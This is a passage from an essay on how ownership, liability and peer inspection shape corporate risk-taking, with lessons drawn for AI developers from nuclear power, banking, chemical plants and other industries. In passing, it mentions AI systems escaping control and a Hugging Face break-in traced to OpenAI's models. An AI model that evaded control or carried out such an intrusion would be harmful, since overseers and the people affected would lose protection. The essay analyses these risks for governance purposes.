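The Dutch and English states had military and financial interests in the companies they oversaw. Ruoss (2017) argues in a doctoral dissertation that the two states dominated their companies' affairs until about 1650. In 1604 and 1605, the States General repeatedly told the Dutch company to fight harder, and it later paid the company a subsidy. The English company lent the Crown £290,000 between 1669 and 1678. Governments are now customers of AI developers. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and Anthropic lost one over its limits on military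 use. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that differences in company structure matter more as national security stakes rise. The Dutch example also suggests that a government may use its influence to make a company less cautious.

### Is the analogy any good?

In *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (ThePrint, 2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, compares the political power of AI developers with that of the English company. He notes that the heads of AI companies sat beside national leaders at a G7 summit and that people and firms in the industry spent more than $29 million on one congressional primary in New York. He writes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held stock in the company or was paid by it.

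The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the company, makes a similar comparison with large technology firms. In a 2026 New York Times article, as summarised by Common Dreams, he estimates that about 40% of members of Parliament owned shares. The two figures may refer to different years, so it is safer to say only that the company had many supporters in Parliament. Dalrymple draws a hopeful lesson from 1858, that "states can master corporations", though he thinks today's governments lack the courage to do so.

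Both writers cite the company's army, which Mukunda puts at 260,000 men and Dalrymple at more than 200,000. Mukunda describes the company as answerable only to its shareholders. That was roughly true in 1765, but the army reached that size long after 1784, when ministers were supervising the company's military decisions. The company at its peak is therefore a better example of a company and a state working together than of a company beyond the state's control.

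Unlike the East India companies, AI developers have no monopoly. Customers of one developer can switch to another, and no navy keeps competitors out. But competition can make restraint harder, as the developers' retreat from their promises to pause suggests. Mukunda accepts that no company monopolises AI and thinks a contest among several could be more intense. The state could also take away an East India company's monopoly by declining to renew its charter, whereas no government could restrain the whole AI industry by withholding one charter.

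AI developers also have no territory, and they cannot tax or imprison anyone. The Banda Islands and Bengal suffered because a company with soldiers could take what it wanted from them. Most of the harm that people fear from AI would instead come from accidents, misuse by customers or systems that escape control. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about how owners and governments supervise a dangerous company than about what an AI disaster would look like.

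The difference in speed matters most, and it makes Dalrymple's lesson less reassuring. Parliament needed 19 years to gain real control over the company's decisions in Bengal and 93 to remove the company. It could take that long because Britain itself was never in danger. Modern governments can move faster when voters are affected, as they did within about two weeks over Grok's images. But they had no chance to stop the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which even OpenAI traced to its models only afterwards. If an AI system caused irreversible harm, a law passed 19 years later would not help the victims, just as London's reforms came too late for those who starved in 1770.

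## Nuclear power: ownership, insurance and mutual inspection

In September 1957, three months before the first full-scale nuclear power plant in the United States started up, the Price-Anderson Act capped what electricity companies could owe for a nuclear accident. Congress passed it because the companies were unwilling to risk bankruptcy over an accident whose cost nobody could estimate. Private companies have owned most American reactors ever since, and their record shows how shareholder-owned companies manage a danger that could cost far more than they are worth.

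### Who pays after an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and can shut them down. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the insurance amounts in force in 2025. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor owner in the country pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments "retrospective premiums", because owners pay them only after an accident.

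With 95 reactors in the pool, the shared payments can reach about $15 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, owners pay a surcharge of up to 5%. Owners owe nothing above a total of roughly $16.3 billion, and Congress has promised only to decide whether further relief is necessary. The act runs until the end of 2065.

| Who pays, $bn | Accident costing the public 10 | Accident costing the public 100 |
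|---|---|---|
| The site's insurer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All reactor owners, equally per reactor | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | 0 | 0.8 |
| Taxpayers if Congress agrees, otherwise the victims | 0 | 83.7 |

In the smaller accident, every owner, including the company that caused it, pays $100 million per reactor. If that company has only one reactor, it pays 1% of the harm it did to the public, compared with less than 0.2% in the larger accident. It would also lose its reactor and have to clean up the site, which is a much stronger financial reason to be careful.

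### A subsidy for danger?

The economist Anthony Heyes objects that the act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside the plant. Like limited liability, this gives a company less reason to be careful, and it also lets nuclear plants sell electricity for less than its true cost. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) adds that the liability limit left the NRC to set safety standards, and it considers those standards wastefully strict. The subsidy from the liability limit was probably larger in the past. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the required cover at about $660 million, and the ceiling has since risen about 25-fold, without adjusting for inflation.

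Defenders of the act say it gets money to victims quickly. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, roughly half of the private insurance available. Other claims took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

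Abolishing the ceiling would also help victims less than it seems, because limited liability would still protect shareholders. Japanese law set no ceiling on what the owner of the Fukushima plant owed after the 2011 accident, but the company could not pay, and the government took control of it. Without a shared pool, a small American operator would probably leave its victims with far less than $16 billion. However, Congress could keep the pool and abolish only the ceiling, which would give wealthy owners more reason to be careful.

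The pool might also improve safety by giving each owner a reason to watch the others. But Trout points out that although Congress created the pool in 1975, owners did not set up an effective system of mutual inspection until after Three Mile Island. Each reactor's share was then at most $5 million, so owners had little to fear from the pool and were much more afraid for the survival of the whole industry.

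### Hostages of each other

In December 1979, US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the head of Detroit Edison telling other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Electricity can come from other sources, so governments could close every reactor after an accident at one. Japan kept nearly all of its reactors shut for several years after Fukushima.

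Every company licensed to build or run an American commercial reactor belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which currently has 22 members. INPO describes its methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It makes a major visit to each plant about every two years. A full review team has about 18 to 25 people, some on loan from other operators. The team watches crews handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, training, fire protection and management against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. Each plant gets a score from 1 (best) to 5.

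INPO reports the results to the company's chief executive in person. It also briefs boards that invite it, and can go to the board if management does not respond. Directors can therefore hear about dangers from people who do not work for the chief executive.

At first INPO sent its reports to the whole industry to shame the worst plants. Chief executives worried that the reports might harm them, and inspectors toned down their criticism. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, which its leaders say made discussions franker. It still used shame at an annual closed meeting, where its president showed all the chief executives how their plants ranked. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". The public does not see the scores, but INPO has committed to making sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules.

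A bad score also costs an operator money, because INPO passes its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the operators own together, and the results affect their premiums. According to Trout, NEIL sells policies only to INPO members. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site, and NEIL is the only company that currently provides it. A company that INPO suspended could therefore lose the insurance the NRC requires, so membership is much less voluntary than it looks.

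INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers repeatedly failed to fix problems that INPO inspectors had found. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, without much effect. A panel from other nuclear companies then criticised senior management so harshly that the board made the top managers retire early. Pressure from the NRC also contributed, as it had ordered the plant shut in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. Trout writes that INPO gave the NRC damaging information about the company.

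American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer, and the country has had no comparable accident since. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also changed its oversight, operators gained experience, and larger companies took over many plants. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives most of the credit to the companies' own teams.

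A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

### Reactors sold to companies that lived on the market price

In the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies selling power at market prices between 1999 and 2007. A regulated utility charged customers enough to cover its approved costs and a return on its investment, so it lost little if a reactor ran badly. The new owners kept the extra profit if a reactor ran well and bore the losses if it didn't, and critics feared that they would cut corners.

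Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that stayed with regulated utilities. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed at all reactors at once, such as a new federal rule. She also controlled for differences in technology and size.

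Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so Hausman measured smaller problems that probably go with it. She counted fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. She also measured workers' exposure to radiation. Compared with the other reactors, those that were sold improved on all of these measures, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. They improved even though they were producing about 10% more electricity and so had more hours in which something could go wrong.

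Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on initiating events. After correcting what they considered errors, they found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) answered their criticisms in *Comment*. Davis and Wolfram's results help to settle the more important question of whether safety got worse. They found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns after the sales. That fall could be due to chance, but their data rule out an increase of more than about 5%. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that everyday safety did not deteriorate, but much weaker evidence that it improved.

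Most of the regulated utilities in the study also belonged to shareholders, so it does not compare profit-seeking companies with public-spirited ones. The sales changed how owners made money more than they changed the owners' legal form. Better performance may not require private ownership. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites research on Indian states that moved coal-fired plants into separate state-owned companies and had 25% fewer forced outages.

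### Why an idle reactor makes its owner careful

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. Davis and Wolfram give the example of a two-reactor plant with a capacity of 2,000 megawatts. At $60 per megawatt-hour, it earns $120,000 an hour and uses only about $14,000 worth of fuel. The company must pay its staff whether or not the plant runs. A month's shutdown costs about $86 million in lost sales.

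Suppose a repair keeps a reactor idle for 7 days but makes a 100-day shutdown less likely. The repair pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that shutdown by more than 7 percentage points. Avoiding the lost income is reason enough for the owner to do the repair, even if the owner does not care about the neighbours. The neighbours are safer too, as long as the faults that cause shutdowns are also the ones that could lead to a disaster.

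Hausman warns that this depends on a regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, since an owner might otherwise keep a faulty reactor running. She also suspects that the incentive weakens when a plant is about to close for good, because a repair then protects very little future income. Taylor and Wolak describe how high electricity prices could also discourage an owner from shutting down. In the summer of 2011, the price in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, so a reactor could earn as much in one hour as in two ordinary days. An owner who would normally stop for a suspected fault might keep going at that price.

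Owners can also misjudge the risk. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The delay gave the owner about six more weeks of operation, but the plant then lost two years of operation. The owner had a good financial reason to inspect early, but only if it took the danger seriously.

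### When early release pays better

A developer may earn the most from an AI model soon after releasing it, before rivals catch up. Suppose a developer expects to lead for 90 days and can spend 7 of them on further safety tests. If there is a 2% chance that a hidden danger would force it to withdraw the model for the whole period, tests that removed this risk completely would save it an average of 1.8 days of its lead. Because the tests would take 7 days, the developer would lose money by running them, however many people the danger threatened.

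AI developers profit from fixing frequent faults. Trout gives the example of models that invent facts, which puts off business customers, so the first company to solve the problem would gain a large advantage. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable reward, because customers cannot easily see that a developer has done it. The profit motive therefore protects the public when dangerous faults are likely to cost the company money soon and fixing them costs less than leaving them. Reactors often meet both conditions, but an AI model with a short lead over its competitors and a rare but serious flaw does not.

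Carelessness can still hurt a developer's business. OpenAI, for example, paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. But xAI found new investors during the Grok scandal, so a public failure does not reliably cut off a developer's funding.

### What AI developers could copy

AI developers could start inspecting one another without a new law. Inspectors on loan from rival companies could score each developer's testing and monitoring, then report directly to its board. Such inspectors might have warned OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee before the Hugging Face break-in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, could organise these inspections, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

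Commercial secrecy would be a bigger obstacle for AI developers than it was for nuclear companies, most of which served separate areas when they founded INPO. Encouragingly, the nuclear companies continued to share safety information after some of them began to compete. But a reactor's safety record reveals little about how to build a better reactor, whereas an inspector who studies an unreleased AI model may learn how to copy it. Developers would need to limit what information inspectors could take away with them, and competition law might restrict what the developers could agree on.

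AI developers also have less reason to fear one another's accidents than nuclear operators do. The governments that blocked Grok did not block its rivals, and a developer can gain customers from a competitor's scandal. A much worse accident might bring restrictions on every developer, as Trout expects, but governments may also decide they need AI too much to stop it. Taylor and Wolak think a similar belief about banks helps explain why the financial industry never created its own INPO.

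The insurance model is also harder to copy for AI. A nuclear accident can destroy the owner's reactor, so owners want their property insured, and insurers have good reason to inspect it. An AI accident might leave the developer's computers and models undamaged while outsiders suffer all the harm. Researchers are nevertheless studying nuclear liability rules as a precedent for AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

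A licensing regulator is needed mainly for companies that refuse to cooperate. INPO cannot close a plant, but its members know that the NRC can. American AI developers need no licence to train or release a model, so one that failed a peer inspection could ignore the result or leave the scheme. Careful companies would probably join first, while xAI, which did not answer the 2026 safety index's questionnaire, would have little reason to let its rivals inspect it.

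## How liability and ownership changed risk-taking in banks, chemical plants and nursing homes

Hausman compared reactors that American utilities had sold with reactors that had not changed hands. The histories of OpenAI and the East India companies don't allow such a comparison, but economists have made similar ones in banking, chemicals and nursing care, where a law, a court ruling or a sale changed what owners or managers stood to gain or lose and left the business itself much the same.

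### Bankers and their wives' property

In much of nineteenth-century America, a husband took over most of his wife's property when they married, and his creditors could seize it. The New England states passed laws that protected wives' property, but these mainly helped couples who married afterwards. If his bank failed, a banker who had married just before such a law could lose his wife's property as well as his own, while one who had married just after it risked only his own.

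In 19th-century New England, marital property laws limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws passed. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied how this affected banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law passed borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Limiting liability does not seem to have led local firms to invest more.

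The main doubt is that age could explain the result, because men who married after a law passed were probably younger on average, and younger bankers may take more risks whatever the law. But the effects were largest among the bankers whose liability fell the most, which youth alone would not explain. The study is also unusual in measuring what managers could lose. This matters because managers choose the loans, whereas most shareholders only hear about them later.

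### Shareholders who could lose twice

For most of the century before 1933, shareholders in a majority of American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who held a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100. Senator Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of 1864, wanted the rule to keep shareholders and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations".

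Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, tested whether stricter liability affected banks' risk-taking, using data from 1900 to 1915 on listed banks in California, Illinois and Missouri. Banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller share of risky assets, and the value of their assets and shares fluctuated less. They were also less likely to move into risky assets when their net worth fell. Owners of a nearly worthless bank usually have little left to lose, so they may gamble on a recovery. Stricter liability gave them more to lose. The sample included only 84 banks, and the three states differed in more than their liability rules.

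A much larger study, *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021), used records of about 4,200 state-regulated banks in the Great Depression. It compared banks in six states with ordinary limited liability, such as New Jersey and Tennessee, with banks of similar size in neighbouring states with double liability. The banks in each pair of states were in the same Federal Reserve district, so they faced the same central bank policies. Limited-liability banks were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over by another bank, which was then a common way of dealing with a failing one.

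The states in each pair might have differed in other ways, so the study also examined national banks, which had double liability everywhere. If New Jersey's economy had been weaker, its national banks would have suffered too. The gap between state and national banks suggested that liability was the cause.

*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) reports a less encouraging result. It compares state banks with national banks in New York, where both groups had double liability, and in New Jersey, where only the national banks did. Between 1925 and 1929, double liability made no clear difference to how much cash or capital the banks held. But during the Depression, depositors withdrew more from banks with limited liability, which lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months.

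Anderson and colleagues offer an explanation for the lack of effect on risk. Double liability gave shareholders a reason to be careful, but it also promised depositors more money if the bank failed. Depositors who felt safe had less reason to watch the bank and withdraw at the first sign of recklessness, so the two effects could cancel out.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in cash or borrowing before the Depression. Limited-liability banks may have made riskier loans, which would hardly show in old balance sheets, or taken desperate gambles after their first losses. Or they may have failed partly because frightened depositors withdrew their money, in which case the 29% figure overstates how much more recklessly these banks behaved.

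Other research is mixed. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* reports that between 1878 and 1912 British banks took less risk when their shareholders were liable for more. But Calomiris and Wilson found that New York City banks with limited liability had less volatile assets between 1929 and 1933, and Grossman found that states with limited liability had fewer bank failures in crises, including 1930. Grossman used statewide totals, which cannot separate the effect of liability from that of bank size or the local economy, so the comparison of 4,200 individual banks is more persuasive. That comparison is fairly good evidence that double liability reduced failures in a severe crisis, though the evidence that it made bankers more careful in good times is weaker.

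The offsetting effect that Anderson and colleagues describe would probably be smaller for an AI developer. Depositors could punish a careless bank by withdrawing their money, but most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have nothing to withdraw from its developer, so promising them compensation would not make them less watchful.

Despite its apparent success, double liability disappeared soon after 1933. Many shareholders resented the rule because they had played no part in running the failed banks and received their bills when they were already in financial trouble. New deposit insurance also made the rule look unnecessary. A rule that makes small investors pay for a disaster may be hardest to defend just after the disaster happens.

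### Savings institutions that belonged to their depositors

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mainly for houses. Some have shareholders, who can profit from reckless loans while the depositors or the deposit insurer bear much of the loss. Others are mutuals, which belong to their depositors and cannot sell shares. The owners of a mutual gain nothing by taking risks at their own expense as depositors. They could still take risks at the insurer's expense, but there are no outside shareholders to profit from doing so, and the managers have jobs to protect.

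*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) compared mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts between 1982 and 1988, when many thrifts were failing. Profits varied more at the shareholder-owned thrifts. When mutuals converted to shareholder ownership, they put more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable.

A mutual chooses whether to convert, so managers who already wanted to take more risks may have converted for that reason. Conversion also brings in new money that the managers must invest somewhere. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) compares two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One stayed mutual, while the other converted and only then became riskier. The converted thrift eventually failed, after making large payments to its controlling shareholders. This order of events counts against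 the idea that the thrift had always been reckless, though its managers might have planned the strategy first and converted to carry it out.

The difference appeared again in the housing crash two decades later. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (2025) compares mutuals with shareholder-owned thrifts about the size of a community bank. Mutuals failed much less often between 2007 and 2013, even after the study controlled for local economic conditions and differences between the thrifts. Construction and land development was the only type of lending in which a heavy concentration predicted failure.

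By 2007, many mutuals had converted, and those that remained may have been the most cautious. Mutuals also have difficulty growing quickly because they cannot raise money from investors, and slow growth may have protected them more than their owners' wishes did. Still, two studies of different crises found the same pattern. A frontier AI developer could not easily become a mutual because it needs far more outside money than a local lender. The people it might harm would also have to own it, and they could be almost anyone.

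### Chemical plants after the Bestfoods ruling

If a subsidiary cannot pay for the damage it causes, limited liability usually protects its parent company. But American appeals courts disagreed about when the federal law on polluted sites required a parent to pay for cleaning up after a subsidiary. The Supreme Court settled the matter in 1998 in *United States v. Bestfoods*, ruling that owning and controlling a subsidiary does not normally make the parent liable. The parent has to pay if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the legal separation between the two companies.

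The 1998 ruling gave new protection to parent companies in regions whose courts had been strict, but changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two kinds of region before and after the ruling. They found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%.

Pollution rose because the plants spent less on keeping their waste clean, not because they produced more. They cut production-related measures against pollution by 15% to 17%, according to *Discussion*, Sussman's (2019) commentary on the study. Akey and Appel found that less solvent subsidiaries drove the increase in pollution, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. A subsidiary with plenty of money would still have had to pay for its own pollution, whatever happened to its parent.

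Another change in the formerly strict regions at about the same time might explain the rise in emissions, but it would have to have affected mainly subsidiaries with little money and cut their spending on pollution control without cutting their output. A more serious limit is that a 5% to 9% rise in emissions does not measure how many more people fell ill. Plants also report their own emissions, so the rise could reflect more honest reporting rather than more pollution, though it is hard to see why better legal protection would make a plant report more.

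*Bestfoods* changed only one part of the law. The subsidiaries remained liable, and environmental regulators could still inspect and fine them. Removing all liability would presumably have a larger effect.

### DuPont's bill for C8

DuPont's Teflon plant in West Virginia spent decades releasing a toxic chemical called C8, or PFOA, which contaminated the drinking water of nearby towns. Researchers later linked the chemical to kidney cancer and other diseases. In February 2017 DuPont settled thousands of claims for $671 million. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), put the total cost to the company at around $1 billion and asked why a respected firm had let it happen.

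Internal documents that emerged in court show that DuPont's managers knew in 1984 that C8 had reached local drinking water. They discussed ways of reducing emissions but found them economically unattractive. Shapira and Zingales conclude that, on reasonable assumptions about the chance of being caught, polluting was the more profitable choice at the time. They reject ignorance, bad luck and betrayal of the shareholders as explanations.

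The calculation compares the cost of preventing the pollution with the expected cost of paying for it later. A company that can earn a return on its money will count a distant bill as much smaller than an immediate one. Polluting pays if

A > p × L ÷ (1 + r)^T,

where A is the cost of prevention, p is the probability of having to pay, L is the eventual bill, r is the yearly return the company expects on its money, and T is the number of years until it pays.

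To illustrate how strong the effect of delay is, suppose L is $1 billion and r is 10%. The table shows the most, in millions of dollars, that a company interested only in money would have spent on prevention in 1984.

| Years until payment | Certain to pay | 50% chance of paying | 25% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 10 | 386 | 193 | 96 |
| 20 | 149 | 74 | 37 |
| 33 (1984 to 2017) | 43 | 22 | 11 |

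At a 10% annual return, even a company that was certain to be caught would have spent no more than $43 million in 1984 to avoid a $1 billion bill in 2017. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the limit would have been $11 million. DuPont paid some of the money before 2017, so the delay in the last row is too long. At a 5% return, the limit for a company certain to be caught would have been $200 million.

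Delay made the bill cheaper for the company but did not help the people who drank the water, many of whom fell ill long before it paid. If courts added interest from the date of the harm at the company's own rate of return, the company would no longer save money by waiting. The chance of never having to pay would still lower its expected bill.

A larger bill decades later would have made little difference. In 2023, DuPont and two former parts of its business agreed to pay American water suppliers about another $1.2 billion over C8 and related chemicals. Discounted at 10% a year to 1984, that adds only about $29 million to the cost.

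Fines and bad publicity could have acted faster than lawsuits, but both depend on somebody outside the company knowing about the danger, and DuPont controlled most of the information about C8. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in the final version of their article, examine how litigation, regulation and reputation can all fail at the same time. One failure contributed to the others, since a regulator or journalist who does not know about a danger cannot alert the people who might sue.

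One company's case cannot show how common such decisions are. Lawsuits made DuPont's documents public, but there are no comparable records from firms that prevented similar pollution or were never caught. The probability of being caught is also an assumption, because nobody can know what DuPont's managers believed in 1984. The case does show that better corporate governance in the usual sense may not help. Directors who made DuPont's managers serve shareholders more faithfully would have had no reason to stop the pollution.

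Frontier AI developers also know far more about their products than outsiders do, as the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in showed. Some harms from AI would be obvious at once, so delay would do little to protect the developer. A slow harm that is hard to trace to one model, such as damage to children's development, would be much more like C8.

### Nursing homes under private equity

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and, usually, a lot of borrowed money, then try to sell them at a profit within a few years. Their managers have a strong incentive to raise profits quickly. These firms owned less than 1% of American skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

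Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that researchers could separate the effect of private equity from that of the ordinary profit motive because most American nursing homes were already run for profit. Private equity firms also bought both single homes and chains, so the researchers could account for the effects of joining a chain.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, followed nursing home patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Homes tended to admit healthier patients after private equity firms bought them, which would have made a simple comparison of death rates misleading. The researchers corrected for this using differences in how far patients lived from private equity-owned homes and from other homes, because people often choose a home nearby and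 distance should have little to do with how ill they are.

The corrected estimate is that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised deaths during a short stay and the following 90 days by 11%. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10%, or an estimated 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. The homes employed fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards, their patients lost more mobility, and management fees rose.

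The correction fails if people who live near private equity homes are sicker in ways that the data do not capture. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the fall in staffing is a plausible cause of the extra deaths. The buyers brought debt, a short investment horizon and strong rewards for managers all at once, so it is hard to tell from the study which of these caused the harm.

Stronger profit incentives made nursing homes deadlier but did not make nuclear reactors less safe. An idle reactor costs its owner money, whereas a nursing home saves money as soon as it employs fewer nurses. The home may lose very few customers by doing so, because families cannot easily judge the care and frail patients seldom move.

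### Companies that foundations own

In northern Europe, nonprofit foundations own or control some very large businesses. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe created in 1889, owns the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk through shares with extra votes. OpenAI's structure is closer to these arrangements than to the ownership of a bank or a nursing home.

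*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues, compared Danish companies with and without foundation owners. Foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. Comparisons with listed companies suggest that foundation-owned companies earn similar profits with less risk but grow more slowly.

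In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen says that industrial foundations live five times as long as other companies. But founders normally give a business to a foundation only after it has succeeded, whereas ordinary companies include every small venture that fails within two years. A fair test would compare foundation-owned companies with others that were equally large, old and profitable when the foundation took over. Even then, the foundation-owned companies might last longer because founders who choose a foundation were already more patient.

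The industry also funds some of the research. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer, has funded a project on foundation-owned companies. *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*, the foundation's own page, describes the project as useful for governing such companies. This funding is a reason to want similar results from researchers with other funders, though it does not make the findings wrong, and Danish business records are unusually complete.

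A company that borrows little is less likely to go bankrupt, but it can still harm outsiders. The German engineering firm Bosch, which belongs almost entirely to a charitable foundation, supplied engine-control systems that Volkswagen and others used to cheat on diesel emissions tests. In 2019, Bosch paid a €90 million fine for failing in its duty of supervision.

A foundation can also want its company to move faster. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in the weight-loss drug market, the Novo Nordisk Foundation demanded a more thorough change of directors than the board would accept. The chair and the other independent directors left, and the head of the foundation took over as chair. The foundation used its power over the company because of commercial competition. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it could have similar reasons to act if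 OpenAI fell behind.

### Public benefit corporations

Research on public benefit corporations (PBCs) has so far dealt mainly with money and survival. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, studied every Delaware PBC and found that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary corporations. This is partly because some investors want to support a social purpose. These investors put more into PBCs when they raise funds dedicated to such purposes, and less after states restrict investing on environmental or social grounds. The legal form therefore does not seem to deter investors, at least from young companies that appeal to them for other reasons.

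*Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) followed Californian firms founded in 2012 and 2013 until 2025 and found that benefit corporations survived at slightly lower rates than ordinary start-ups. However, a start-up's failure does not show that it endangered the public, and a firm could fail because it spent money on being careful.

Neither study measures whether PBCs cause fewer accidents, pollute less or take smaller risks with other people's safety. Any effect may be hard to find because the legal form binds a company only loosely. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that a Delaware PBC can become an ordinary corporation by amending its charter, and that it may drop its social goals under pressure from investors without amending anything. A useful study would compare PBCs whose charters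 contain stronger protections with PBCs that rely on the ordinary rules.

### Larger harms and races

The best-supported finding is that people take more risk when others will bear more of the losses. Studies of New England bankers, banks in the Depression and chemical plants after *Bestfoods* all support it, and each had a credible comparison group. The nursing home study is about as strong, but it concerns profit-seeking where customers cannot see quality and has little to do with liability. The evidence on mutual thrifts is good, but selection is harder to rule out. Foundation ownership is clearly associated with stability and low debt, but the evidence that it causes them is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on harm to outsiders.

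All of these effects are moderate, and they come from businesses that failed often enough for researchers to count the failures. No study covers a case where the damage was many times what the company responsible was worth. DuPont was worth far more than its bill for C8, and a failed bank could usually repay part of what it owed. The closest evidence, from the subsidiaries with little money in Akey and Appel's study, suggests that liability loses its effect as the possible damage outgrows a firm's assets.

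Double liability would not have changed the owners' decision in the earlier example of a developer worth $100 billion. Their expected gain would have fallen from $14 billion to $9 billion (0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200), and they would still have gone ahead. They would have declined only if they stood to lose more than $380 billion, nearly four times what the company was worth, and few investors would buy shares on those terms.

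Competition causes a different problem, because the comparisons in these studies work only if the firms that a change did not affect carry on as before. A chemical plant in one region had little reason to pollute more when a plant elsewhere became cleaner. But if a rule slowed one AI developer, its rivals might speed up to take its customers, which could cancel the benefit to the public, or slow down because they no longer feared being overtaken, which could double it. In either case, comparing the slowed developer with its rivals would give the wrong estimate of the rule's effect.

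## Boeing and the duty of directors to watch over safety

Boeing has the ordinary structure of a large American company. Shareholders elect its directors, most of whom come from outside the company, and no founder, trust or nonprofit can override them. On 29 October 2018, one of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software meant to stop the plane from climbing too steeply acted on wrong readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

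Shareholders used their legal right to inspect company records, then sued the directors for failing to watch over safety. In September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main part of the case go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). At that stage she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, but they drew heavily on Boeing's own minutes and emails, so they are probably a fair guide to what the board did.

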